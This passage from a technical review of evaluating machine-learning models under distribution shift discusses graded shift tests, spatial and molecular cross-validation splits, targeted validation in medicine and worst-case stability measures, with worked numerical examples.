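Spectra separates the training and test sets by deleting samples. In the example with five samples, only three were left at the severe end, and a model trained on less data would do worse even without a shift. Dividing the remaining samples 80:20 keeps the training and test sets in proportion but does not replace the deleted samples. To control for the smaller training set, evaluators can train another model at each level on a random sample of the same size and test it on a random held-out set. Suppose the readmission model's error rises from 10% with 10,000 training records to 16% at the most severe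 level, with 2,000. If a model trained on 2,000 random records has an error of 13%, half of the 6-point increase comes from the smaller training set. The shift ladder avoids this problem by comparing each model's score after the shift with the same model's score on its own random test set.

Splitting the records of one unit between sets can also distort the comparison. The jet-engine data contain many records of each engine, and Lawal and colleagues tried calibrating their intervals on engines that were also in the training data. Those engines were easier to predict, so the intervals were too narrow. On new engines with the same kind of fault, split conformal prediction had a coverage of 0.90, compared with 0.96 when the calibration engines were not in the training data. Keeping all the records of an engine, a patient or a building in one set prevents this.

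Target cases may also be inherently harder or easier to predict, as off-peak traffic was easier. To control for this, the model can be compared with one of the same kind fitted to the target, as Andrews and colleagues did. The readmission model's error for older patients was 28% at the second hospital, 10 points higher than at the first. If a model fitted at the second hospital had an error of 25% for these patients, only 3 of the 10 points would come from using a model from elsewhere.

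Extreme damage can leave an image that no longer shows the object, so *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues instead set their strongest level so that accuracy would stay above chance. *AegisBench* divides results by the model's score on clean data, which adjusts for the dataset's difficulty but not for test cases that become harder as the level rises.

A poorly chosen definition of similarity can produce a convincing curve that measures the wrong thing. Ektefaie and colleagues saw a sign of this in the rifampicin data. At parameters of 0.9 and above, the convolutional network's AUC varied widely between splits of the same severity, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10. Most resistance mutations lie in one short region of a gene, and the network did worse when the training and test mutations covered different parts of it (the rank correlation was −0.51 at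 a parameter of 0.9). They had defined similarity as sharing a mutation, which takes no account of position. ESM2, which processes a longer stretch of sequence at once, did not have this problem.

Repeating each level with several random splits makes such variation visible. Ektefaie and colleagues also treat a curve that rises with severity as a warning. A flat curve is also suspect because it could mean either that the model is robust or that the chosen similarity is irrelevant to the task. Their example of an irrelevant property is the number of adenines in a DNA sequence, which should not matter for predicting where proteins bind. A test graded by that number might show no drop in performance for a model that fails on every new binding site. The control is to repeat the test with a second definition of similarity, based on what is known about how the inputs produce the outcome.

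Averaging over the levels can hide the most important result. For rifampicin, the logistic regression had an area under the curve of 0.86, even though its performance fell to chance at the last level. A steady fall from about 0.95 to 0.5 would give an area of about 0.73, so the model must have done well over most of the range and then deteriorated sharply. For isoniazid, another antibiotic, the same method also fell from above 0.9 to 0.5, but the area was 0.74, which suggests a more gradual decline. The area distinguishes the two declines, but 0.86 alone would badly mislead a user whose samples have no overlap with the training data.

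Averages over corruptions have the same weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) pools all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C into one test set per severity level, though the corruptions may differ greatly in difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency, but their summary score gives all 15 types equal weight. Images from a fixed indoor camera will never contain snow or fog, but may contain noise every evening. Developers should therefore report results for each corruption and level separately, and average them only with weights that reflect the intended use.

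## How severe should the test be for a given use?

A graded test gives a model's error at many severities, but a hospital or laboratory wants one estimate for the cases it will see. So the right severity depends on the intended use, and someone has to define that use before choosing a test. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term to mean estimating how well a clinical model performs in its intended population and setting.

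Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from Manchester and validated it at other Manchester hospitals. Those results are good evidence for Manchester but of limited value for London. A later validation in Australia and New Zealand moved further from the original data, yet it offers little evidence about British hospitals. On Sperrin and colleagues' view, a harder test is better only if the intended use is harder too. If a model will only ever serve the hospital that supplied its data, they think a thorough internal validation may be enough, provided the dataset is large and the developers correct for overfitting.

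### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test that is too easy can lead people to trust a model that will fail. If the test is too hard, they may reject a useful model, or prefer another that does better only on cases that won't come up in use. Map-makers face both risks because they measure a quantity such as soil carbon at a few convenient places and predict it everywhere else.

Suppose soil scientists have sampled soil at eight points along a road, in pairs: at 0 and 1 km, 20 and 21 km, 100 and 101 km, and 120 and 121 km. They want predictions for nine places between the pairs: at 10 km, every 10 km from 30 to 90 km, and at 110 km. They can test a model by holding out some samples and predicting them from the rest.

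| | Average distance to the nearest training sample | Range |
|---|---|---|
| In use, at the nine places | 19.3 km | 9 to 39 km |
| Test: hold out one sample at a time | 1 km | 1 km |
| Test: hold out one pair at a time | 19.5 km | 19 to 20 km |
| Test: hold out half the road at a time | 89.5 km | 79 to 100 km |

Holding out single samples makes the test too easy, because a model can do well by copying the value from 1 km away. Holding out half the road makes it too hard, because every test sample is at least twice as far from the training data as any place on the map will be. Holding out pairs gives nearly the right average distance, although no test sample is as near as 9 km or as far as 39 km from the training data.

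### Matching the distances on a map

*kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice with k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching. In k-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into $k$ groups, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. Distance matching looks for the folds that best reproduce the distances in use.

It compares two distributions. For each of the $n$ places on the map, let $d_i$ be the distance to the nearest training point. For each of the $m$ training points, let $d^*_j$ be the distance to the nearest training point outside its own fold. The shares of these distances that are no greater than $r$ are

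$$G(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{d_i\le r\},\qquad G^*(r)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{d^*_j\le r\},$$

and the mismatch between them is the area between the two curves:

$$W=\int\left|G^*(r)-G(r)\right|dr.$$

$W$ is again the Wasserstein-1 distance, but here it is between two sets of distances instead of two sets of inputs. On the road, $W$ is 18.3 km for single samples, 8.6 km for pairs and 70.2 km for halves, so pairs give the closest match.

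The algorithm first tests whether the training points are closer to one another than the places on the map are to the training points. If they aren't, it returns random folds. Otherwise it groups the training points by location into $q$ clusters and merges these into $k$ folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds. It repeats this for up to 100 values of $q$, from $k$ to the number of training points, and keeps the folds with the smallest $W$. A low $q$ holds out whole regions, so the held-out points are far from the nearest remaining training points. As $q$ rises, these distances shrink towards those from leaving out one point at a time.

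To test whether this works, Linnenbrink and colleagues needed maps whose true error they could compute, so they invented a quantity that depended on climate and calculated it for the whole Iberian Peninsula. They then placed 100 sampling points in each of five patterns, including regular, random and strongly clustered ones, and fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each sample. They repeated this 100 times, which gave 500 models.

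Random ten-fold cross-validation was reliable when the samples were scattered at random, but it made the maps look more accurate than they were when the samples were clustered. Spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole regions, overstated the error, except for the root mean squared error under strong clustering. Estimates from spatial cross-validation also varied more than those of any other method. Distance matching gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five sampling patterns.

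The researchers also checked whether a closer match gives a better estimate. They kept every candidate set of folds and compared $W$ with the gap between estimated and true accuracy. The gap grew with $W$, which explained 66% of its variation for root mean squared error and 73% for mean absolute error. This strongly supports matching the test to the use, but it comes from one simulated quantity. In a second simulation, which mapped plant biomass across Europe from 5,000 points, $W$ explained only 28% of the variation. For the most clustered samples there, even the distance-matched estimates were too optimistic.

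The smallest $W$ doesn't always give the best estimate. For strongly clustered samples in Iberia, two folds matched the distances most closely but overestimated the error, and four or six folds did better. Linnenbrink and colleagues think this is probably because, with two folds, each model trains on only about half the data. Ektefaie and colleagues' Spectra has the same problem in its most severe splits.

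Distance matching also requires knowing the prediction area in advance. If that area changes after the test, the estimate may no longer apply. If the model will be used in a different region altogether, there may be no way to split the training points that gives distances as long as those to the new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues always prefer a random sample of new measurements from across the prediction area, and they recommend their method for when nobody can collect one.

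### When the sample favours certain conditions

Sampled places can differ from the rest of the map in ways other than distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, simulated a quantity that was four times as variable at the eastern edge of a map as at the western edge. They sampled it at random, in clusters, and preferentially toward one end. Distance matching removed the bias for the clustered samples but not for the preferential samples, because the test still contained the wrong mix of easy and hard places.

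Their remedy leaves the folds alone and changes how much each test case counts. They describe every case by its distance to the training data and by environmental conditions, and divide each of these into classes. Then they choose weights $w_i$, adding up to 1, so that each class has the same share of the weight as it has of the map:

$$\sum_{i\in c}w_i=\text{share of the map in class }c,\qquad \hat R=\sum_i w_i L_i,$$

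where $L_i$ is the loss on test case $i$. To have cases at every distance, they hold out one point at a time and also delete the training points within a radius that varies at random. The weighted estimates were nearly unbiased for all three kinds of sample. So were estimates with density-ratio weights, the approach that the shift ladder's weighted method uses for its intervals.

They also applied the method to nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, at 503 monitoring stations in Germany. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict, but the map covers the whole country. The weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the others, including those from ordinary random cross-validation. Random splits are usually suspected of being too easy a test, but this one apparently overestimated the error.

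The true error for Germany is unknown, so this interpretation relies on the simulations, but a rough calculation supports it. The pollution that a simple model could not explain had three times as much variance in urban areas as in rural ones. If squared error follows the same pattern, with 3 units in the crowded 2% of the map and 1 unit elsewhere, an unweighted test averages 2 units and the whole map averages 1.04. The root mean squared errors are then 1.41 for the test and 1.02 for the map, which is 28% lower.

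Weighting reduced the effective sample size to only 63, because a few rural stations carried so much of the weight. It also cannot account for conditions missing from the test data. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large health study restricted to people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's performance uncertain for anyone younger or older.

### Choosing a split for new molecules

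Drug chemists also have to choose how severe the test should be, but they have no map on which to measure distance. They usually compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of the small substructures each molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number found in either, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Chemists split datasets in several standard ways, which differ greatly in severity. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* measured the similarity between each test molecule and its nearest training molecule over 60 datasets. The average was 0.72 for random splits and 0.63 for scaffold splits, which keep molecules with the same core structure together. It was 0.42 for Butina splits and 0.38 for UMAP splits, both of which hold out clusters of similar molecules. The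 paper describes the UMAP split as the most dissimilar "and hence realistic", but that follows only if the molecules chemists will screen are equally far from the training data. For a project that makes small changes to a known drug, a random split may be more realistic.

*Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution* (Tossou, Wognum et al., 2023) presents MOOD, a protocol for matching the severity of a test to the intended use. It measures how far the molecules that chemists intend to score are from the training set, does the same for the test molecules under each candidate split, and chooses the split whose distances best resemble those in use. In the paper's experiments, the shifts found in use could reduce performance by up to 60% and the calibration of the model's uncertainty by up to 40%. These are the largest drops, but they show how much a test at the wrong distance can miss.

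The result depends on how one measures distance. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* reports that Tossou and colleagues found the drop in performance depended more on how a model represents molecules than on the type of model. The paper also notes that novel compounds have fingerprint similarities near zero. Fingerprints may therefore fail to distinguish fairly new compounds from entirely new ones, which is where the choice of severity matters most.

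### Weighting a whole curve by the intended use

A company that screens several libraries of molecules would need to make a different MOOD split and retrain its models for each one. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, avoid this by measuring the whole curve once and reweighting it for each library. They call the result AU-GOOD, the area under the "generalisation out-of-distribution" curve.

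The procedure links every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Molecules connected by a chain of links form a group. Whole groups go into the test set, smallest first, until it contains about a fifth of the data. No test molecule then has a similarity above $\lambda$ to any training molecule. Unlike Spectra, this procedure deletes nothing, so the training set stays about the same size at every threshold. Training and testing a model at each threshold gives the curve.

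For the weights, they find the most similar training molecule for each molecule in the target library and count how many of these similarities fall near each threshold. If $\hat R_\lambda$ is the model's average loss at threshold $\lambda$ and $P(\lambda)$ is the share of the library at about that similarity,

$$\text{AU-GOOD}=\sum_\lambda \hat R_\lambda\,P(\lambda).$$

A new library changes only $P(\lambda)$, so nobody has to train another model.

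The calculation makes sense only if performance varies with similarity. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues therefore compute the rank correlation between threshold and performance for many similarity measures. They shortlist the measures that allow the widest range of thresholds and choose the one with the highest correlation. No measure was best for all six of their datasets on drug properties. The chosen measures had correlations of 0.94 for acute toxicity and 0.82 for mutagenicity, but only 0.46 for how long a drug stays in the body. For PAMPA, a laboratory test of how well molecules cross an artificial membrane, the best correlation was 0.13, and the researchers dropped the dataset from the comparison of models. The PAMPA dataset had 1,739 positive results and only 295 negative ones, and most partitions put about two thirds of the negatives in the test set.

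This check catches clear failures but is a weak guarantee, because someone who tries a dozen or more measures and keeps one with a suitable slope will sometimes keep one whose slope arose by chance.

Each threshold is only an upper limit on similarity. At $\lambda=0.9$, no test molecule has a training neighbour more similar than 0.9, but many may have none above 0.5. The procedure also tends to put isolated molecules in the test set. The error at that threshold therefore probably overstates the error on library molecules whose nearest training neighbour has a similarity of 0.9, which would make AU-GOOD somewhat understate the model's performance on libraries similar to the training data. Sorting the test molecules by similarity to their nearest training neighbour would avoid this.

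Fernández-Díaz and colleagues admit that they have no follow-up experiments to confirm the advantages of their method, and that the work on MOOD and Spectra also lacks a check against a "ground truth". The Iberian study could make this check because its authors invented the quantity they mapped. A drug company could do something similar by forecasting a model's error on next year's compounds, then measuring the actual error a year later.

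### Two models and two uses

The weight given to each distance from the training data can decide which model is better. Suppose a laboratory has tested two models on molecules near the training data, at a middle distance and far away. If it uses a model to refine known drugs, 70% of the molecules will be near, 20% at a middle distance and 10% far. If it screens a library of new compounds, the shares will be 10%, 30% and 60%.

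| | Near | Middle | Far | Refining known drugs | Screening new compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 15% | 40% | 10.5% | 29.0% |
| Model B | 10% | 14% | 25% | 12.3% | 20.2% |

For refining known drugs, model A's error is $0.7\times5\%+0.2\times15\%+0.1\times40\%=10.5\%$, lower than B's 12.3%. For screening, B's error is lower by almost nine percentage points. A plain average of the errors at the three distances is 20% for A and 16.3% for B, so a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong model for refining known drugs.

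The laboratory may not need to know its mix exactly. If $m$ and $f$ are the middle and far shares, A's error minus B's, in percentage points, is

$$-5(1-m-f)+m+15f=-5+6m+20f.$$

With a middle share of 20%, the two models perform equally well when the far share $f$ is 19%. A rough estimate of $f$ is good enough unless it is close to 19%.

Sperrin and colleagues recommend the same kind of calculation in medicine. If a model's performance is known for several disease subgroups, a hospital can estimate the model's overall performance on its own patients by weighting the results by the number of those patients in each subgroup. The estimate is least secure for subgroups with large weights and little data.

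Any single score already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. BELKA was a competition to predict which small molecules bind to three proteins. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* reports that 66% of the test molecules were new combinations of familiar building blocks, 4% had new blocks around the familiar core, and 30% had new blocks and a different core. Performance fell from each group to the next, and doing better on familiar molecules did not always mean doing better on the others. With that mix, model B would beat model A by 1.2 points. If the far group shrank from 30% to 20% and the near group grew from 66% to 76%, A would win by 0.8.

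Fernández-Díaz and colleagues compared four models for predicting mutagenicity in a library of known drugs. One was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training molecules. As expected, it did worse than others on molecules with low similarity to the training data. It still came second when the results were weighted to match the library, because most of the library was similar to the training data.

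### When the familiar ranking stops working

Developers often just choose the model that does best on a random held-out test. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied when this is safe. They trained more than 11,000 models of 14 types on eight datasets. For each model, they used one of ten splitting methods to set aside an out-of-distribution test set, then held out a random part of the remaining data as an in-distribution test set. They then correlated the models' AUCs on the two test sets.

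Under scaffold splits, the correlation between models' performance on familiar molecules and on held-out ones was about 0.9. Under splits by cluster, it fell to about 0.4. With K-means clusters, it was between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on the family of models. Under Lo-Hi splits, where no test molecule can have a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule, it was between 0.16 and 0.26.

Scaffold splits preserve the ranking mainly because they are barely more difficult than random ones. The datasets averaged only 1.93 molecules per scaffold, so similar molecules with slightly different cores could easily end up on opposite sides of the split. The average AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the dataset. Fooladi and colleagues caution that this may not hold in the pharmaceutical industry, where chemists often make long series of molecules around one core. Holding out such a series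 could be a much more severe test.

In the results for hERG, a channel in heart cells that drugs should not block, the ranking reverses. "Classical" means random forests and two other established methods. Graph networks are neural networks that work directly on a molecule's atoms and bonds.

| hERG, average AUC | In distribution | Scaffold split | In distribution | UMAP split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
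| Classical models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Graph networks | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The classical models do better than the graph networks on familiar molecules and new scaffolds, but worse on new clusters. The graph networks' lead of 0.04 under UMAP splits is no bigger than the typical variation between individual models and splits, so it is weak evidence for choosing them. It is stronger evidence that the classical models' lead on familiar molecules is no reason to choose them for unfamiliar ones.

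Even the correlation of 0.9 probably overstates how far a developer can rely on familiar data. It was calculated across eight datasets, and some tasks are easier than others for every model on both tests. Those differences raise the correlation but don't help a developer choose a model for one task. When Fooladi and colleagues held out the most dissimilar clusters, the correlation within single datasets was positive for one, negligible for another and negative for a third, although each had few models and a narrow range of scores.

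Distance was more useful here than in the road-traffic study. Ranking the splitting methods by Tanimoto distance gave almost the same order as ranking them by loss of AUC, with a rank correlation of 0.90 or 0.91. The rankings use averages over eight datasets and many models, which remove much of the variation that makes distance a poor guide to one model's loss. A chemist can therefore use Tanimoto distance to choose how to split the data.

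### When the target is unknown or moving

All these methods need a target to match, whether a map, a library or a hospital's patient list. Often nobody has one yet. Even when a target is available, as Sperrin and colleagues point out, people always use a model after they validate it, which leaves a "validation gap" in time.

A developer who is unsure how a model will be used can name several plausible uses and test for each. *Challenging Reaction Prediction Models to Generalize to Novel Chemistry*, a study of models that predict the products of chemical reactions, matches each objective to a way of splitting the data. Holding out whole documents or authors tests how a model will do on chemistry that people have already explored, splitting by date tests future use, and holding out entire reaction types tests new kinds of reaction. A named scenario is easier to debate than a number such as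 "severity 3" because a chemist can say whether the laboratory plans to work on new reaction types. If one model performs best in every scenario, the developer can choose it without knowing which use to expect.

Past shifts can show how severe the scenarios should be. The laboratory in the example could compare each year's compounds with those it had tested earlier. Suppose that in five successive years, 8%, 12%, 9%, 14% and 12% of the compounds were far from the earlier ones, and that the middle share was about 20% each year. Model A would have been the better choice in all five years, since the far share never reached 19%. A hospital can do the same with successive years of admissions, and a company that has expanded into several countries can treat each expansion as a past shift.

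Five years of records may not include a bad year, and the next shift may be larger than any so far, so the test should extend beyond the expected severity. A margin of 5 points above the worst year gives a far share of 19%, where the two models tie. The laboratory would then want better evidence before committing to A. The margin should be wider if the model will go years without an update or if the past record is short.

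But a margin has a cost, just as a hard test does. If the laboratory chose B to be safe and the far share turned out to be 10%, its error would be 12.3% instead of 10.5%. Going straight to the hardest available split, with no reason to expect such cases, amounts to choosing a very large margin without saying so. (Searching for the worst shift of a given size is a separate method, with its own assumptions.)

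### Why matching the inputs is not enough

Every method in this section matches inputs. A matched test gives the right answer only if the model errs as often on the target's cases as on test cases at the same distance. Let $q(b)$ be the share of the target in distance band $b$, and let $e_q(b)$ and $e_p(b)$ be the model's error in that band on the target and on the test data. The matched estimate then misses the true error by

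$$\sum_b q(b)\,\big[e_q(b)-e_p(b)\big].$$

Matching gets $q(b)$ right but leaves the difference in brackets unchanged. For the readmission model, matching the second hospital's age mix perfectly would still give 13% instead of the true 18%.

The bracket can differ from zero even when the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, because distance doesn't capture direction. A distant test case may differ from the training data in ways that the target cases don't. Fooladi and colleagues found that models trained on heavier molecules and tested on lighter ones generally lost more performance than models trained on lighter molecules and tested on heavier ones. More detailed descriptions of the cases, such as Brenning and Suesse's environmental classes, reduce this problem but can't reveal a conditional shift.

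Only outcomes from the target can do that. If the second hospital followed 400 discharged patients, it could estimate the model's overall error to within about four percentage points. This is the simplest form of targeted validation. A clear gap between the observed error and the matched estimate suggests that the relation has changed, or that the matching left out something important.

Where no outcomes are available yet, a hospital can at least estimate a margin from past changes in the relation. According to figures reported by Van Calster and colleagues, EuroSCORE's overestimate of deaths after heart surgery grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7 in ten years, or about 7% a year if the drift was steady. At that rate, a similar model's predicted risks would rise by about 23% relative to actual risks over three years without updating, or by about 50% if the drift were twice as fast. The hospital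 could multiply the model's predictions by 1.23 and, separately, by 1.5, and count how many patients would cross the threshold for a different treatment.

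## How large a shift can a model withstand?

A hospital with no idea what the target will be can't match a test to it, but it can often still say how much error it would tolerate and look for the smallest shift that would push the error past that limit. Suppose the readmission model's error is usually 10% and the limit is 15%. The model then looks either very fragile or fairly sturdy, depending on which changes the hospital considers possible.

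### The smallest shift that does the damage

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the size of this smallest shift. For a loss $R$ and a limit $y$,

$$I_y(p)=\inf_q\{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p):\ \mathbb{E}_q[R]\ge y\},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Nobody could search every possible population $q$ directly, but the problem reduces to finding a single number $\lambda$:

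$$I_y(p)=\sup_\lambda\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda R}]\}.$$

The population that does the damage weights each case in proportion to $e^{\lambda R}$, so cases with a larger loss count for more.

For the readmission model, $R$ is 1 when a prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Raising the share of wrong predictions from 10% to 15% means giving each misjudged patient a weight of 1.5 and every other patient a weight of about 0.94. The divergence is

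$$0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10}+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90}\approx0.012\text{ nats}.$$

This is a tiny shift. The difference in age mix between the two hospitals was 0.22 nats, about 18 times as large.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler, in *The s-value*, propose a closely related measure for statistical conclusions, such as whether a job programme raises earnings. They look for the smallest shift that brings an estimate $\theta$ to zero, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

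$$s(\theta,p)=\sup_q\ e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(q)=0.$$

An s-value near 1 means that a small shift could overturn the conclusion. For the readmission model, let $\theta$ be the error rate minus 15%. The s-value is then $e^{-0.012}\approx0.99$, close to the maximum of 1, so even a very small shift could bring the error rate to 15%.

### Allowing only the age mix to change

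The figure of 0.012 nats comes from a population in which patients the model misjudges are 50% more common, whatever their age or diagnosis. Hospitals don't admit patients on that basis, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler say the overall s-value may be very conservative for this reason. They also define a variable-specific s-value, which lets the distribution of chosen variables change but holds the distribution of everything else fixed given those variables. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the average loss among people with the same values of the chosen variables instead of each person's own loss.

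If age group is the only variable that can change, the loss is 0.08 for every younger patient and 0.18 for every older one. The overall error reaches 15% when 70% of patients are 70 or over, and the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}\approx0.58\text{ nats},$$

about 48 times as large as before. An error of 20% is out of reach, because even a hospital with only older patients would have an error of 18%.

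| What may change | Smallest shift to 15% error | Smallest shift to 20% error | s-value for 15% | Worst error within 0.22 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reweighting of patients | 0.012 nats | 0.044 nats | 0.99 | 35% |
| Only the age mix | 0.58 nats | Never reached | 0.56 | 13% |

The second row is much more reassuring, but it assumes that the model's error rate on older patients stays at 18%. If that rate rose to 28% in a nursing home, the overall error would reach 15% with only 35% older patients, a shift of 0.06 nats.

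It is also hard to say whether 0.58 nats is large, but the hospital can compare it with the differences between real hospitals. Gupta and Rothenhäusler mention a library of reference values that Devaux and Egami built from survey data to show how much datasets usually change from one setting to another.

Namkoong and colleagues tested whether a restricted measure can identify a fragile model before it fails. They took the position of an analyst in 2015 who uses a US health survey to predict which low-income people have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They let ten variables shift, including employment, enrolment in public insurance and the number of home visits by health workers. The limit was an error of 44%, about three times the usual rate.

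| Model | Error on held-out 2015 data | Stability, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The boosted trees became substantially less accurate on data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two models stayed about as accurate as before. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a great deal. The stability measure had correctly ranked them last, which was not possible using the held-out error. But the gaps between the stability scores were misleading. The measure rated logistic regression far above the random forest, and the random forest only slightly above the boosted trees, even though logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well on the later data.

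All three models had to stay below the same error limit. Limiting how far each model's error could rise above its usual level would favour poor models. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move, points out that a weak predictor can degrade little because its performance was already poor. The benchmark therefore scores quality and stability together.

### The worst group of a given size

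The alternative is to fix the size of the shift and report the worst error. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes this as less intuitive, because someone has to choose the size in advance. A size is easier to picture, though, when it is a share of patients. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) look for the subpopulation of a given size on which a model performs worst.

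The user chooses a share $a$ of the population and two sets of variables. The distribution of the immutable variables $Z$ must stay as it is, while the mutable variables $W$ may change among people with the same $Z$. If $\mu(W,Z)$ is the model's average loss for people with those values, the worst-case loss is

$$R_a=\sup_h\ \frac1a\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=a,$$

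where $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines who is in the group. Among people who are alike in $Z$, the method keeps the share $a$ with the highest expected loss. Nobody's weight can therefore grow by more than a factor of $1/a$.

If no variables are immutable and the method can select any patients, the worst half of the training hospital's patients includes everyone the model misclassifies, so the error in that half is $10\%/0.5=20\%$. If the method can select only by age, the worst half contains all the older patients and some of the younger ones. Older patients then make up 40% of that half, and the error is 12%.

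Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained a random forest on emergency visits to one hospital, drawn from a dataset of 278,947 visits, and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. To see what would happen if doctors ordered a laboratory test for different patients, they treated test orders as mutable and demographics and disease status as immutable.

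A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate in the worst subpopulation reached 23% when that group was 39% of the sample. The researchers therefore expected the model to be at least as accurate at the second hospital as in that group. Its accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to its accuracy in the group, and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

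The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals. Matching the overall testing rate also doesn't prove that the shift to the second hospital is among those considered, because two hospitals can order a test equally often for quite different patients. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, since only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

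Among the worst groups, the smaller the group, the weaker the link between having sepsis and getting the test. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the ordering rate reduced performance only slightly. A reviewer could include this limitation on a warning label for the model. Estimates for very small groups are imprecise, so a large dataset may be necessary.

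### Changing named mechanisms

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, specify the changes more tightly. They choose a mechanism, such as how doctors decide whom to test, and add an adjustable amount to its log odds. If $O=1$ means that a doctor orders a test, $A$ is the patient's age and $Y=1$ means that the patient is ill,

$$\operatorname{logit}P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\eta(A,Y)+\delta_0+\delta_1Y.$$

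Here $\eta$ is the current log odds of testing, $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a change for people who are ill. Everything else, including how test results depend on illness, stays the same. A robustness set contains all the populations that result from an allowed range of $\delta$, for example $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda$. Several mechanisms can shift at once.

The worst member of the set is hard to find by reweighting the data, since a few cases may get enormous weights. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the training distribution instead:

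$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The slope $g$ and the curvature $H$ can be estimated from the original data, and standard software then finds the worst $\delta$ quickly. The approximation is good for small shifts but less reliable for large ones.

Researchers tested a method for finding the worst shift within a size limit on populations they could alter at will. They used an image generator to produce faces with known attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick, and trained a classifier to infer gender from the image alone. They then let the frequencies of eight attributes shift, using 31 parameters, and set the maximum size at $\lambda=2$. For each of 100 simulated validation sets, they found the worst shift, generated new faces from the shifted population and measured the classifier's real accuracy on them.

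| Search method | Original accuracy | Predicted accuracy after the shift | Actual accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 91.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Direct reweighting | 91.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% |

Reweighting greatly overstated the effect of the shifts it found, probably because it selected shifts that looked harmful only by chance in the validation set. The approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting did in 96 of the 100 simulations. In one typical case, baldness became more common among older women (from 5% to 11%) and less common among young men (from 38% to 21%). None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much, so a developer who tested random shifts would probably have missed this weakness. With $\lambda=8$, the average drop in accuracy was 23 percentage points instead of about 4.

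The experiment favoured the method because the researchers had written the rules that determined the attributes. With real photographs, someone would have to record the attributes and decide what influences each of them. The set would not include changes in how a face with given attributes looks, such as those caused by a new camera.

### When the worst case could never happen

A worst case may be so unlikely that it is of no use to a hospital. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated disease that half the patients have. Doctors test about 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. A model that predicts illness from the test result and from whether a doctor ordered the test is 75% accurate. In the worst case for any subpopulation smaller than 27% of the patients, doctors test every healthy patient and no ill ones.

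Their reply is to show the worst shift to people who know the field, rule out what could not happen, and search again.

| Allowed change in testing | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | All the healthy tested, none of the ill | 16% |
| Any general change, but a limited extra change for the ill | Nobody tested | 50% |
| The same change in log odds for everyone, with overall testing falling from 50% to 30% at most | Less testing in both groups | 69% |

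The last row describes a plausible situation, such as a hospital with a smaller laboratory. But all three figures are correct for the same model, and a developer can keep tightening the set until the model passes. Each restriction therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result, such as records of how much testing rates vary between hospitals. Writing the restrictions down before running the search is safer still.

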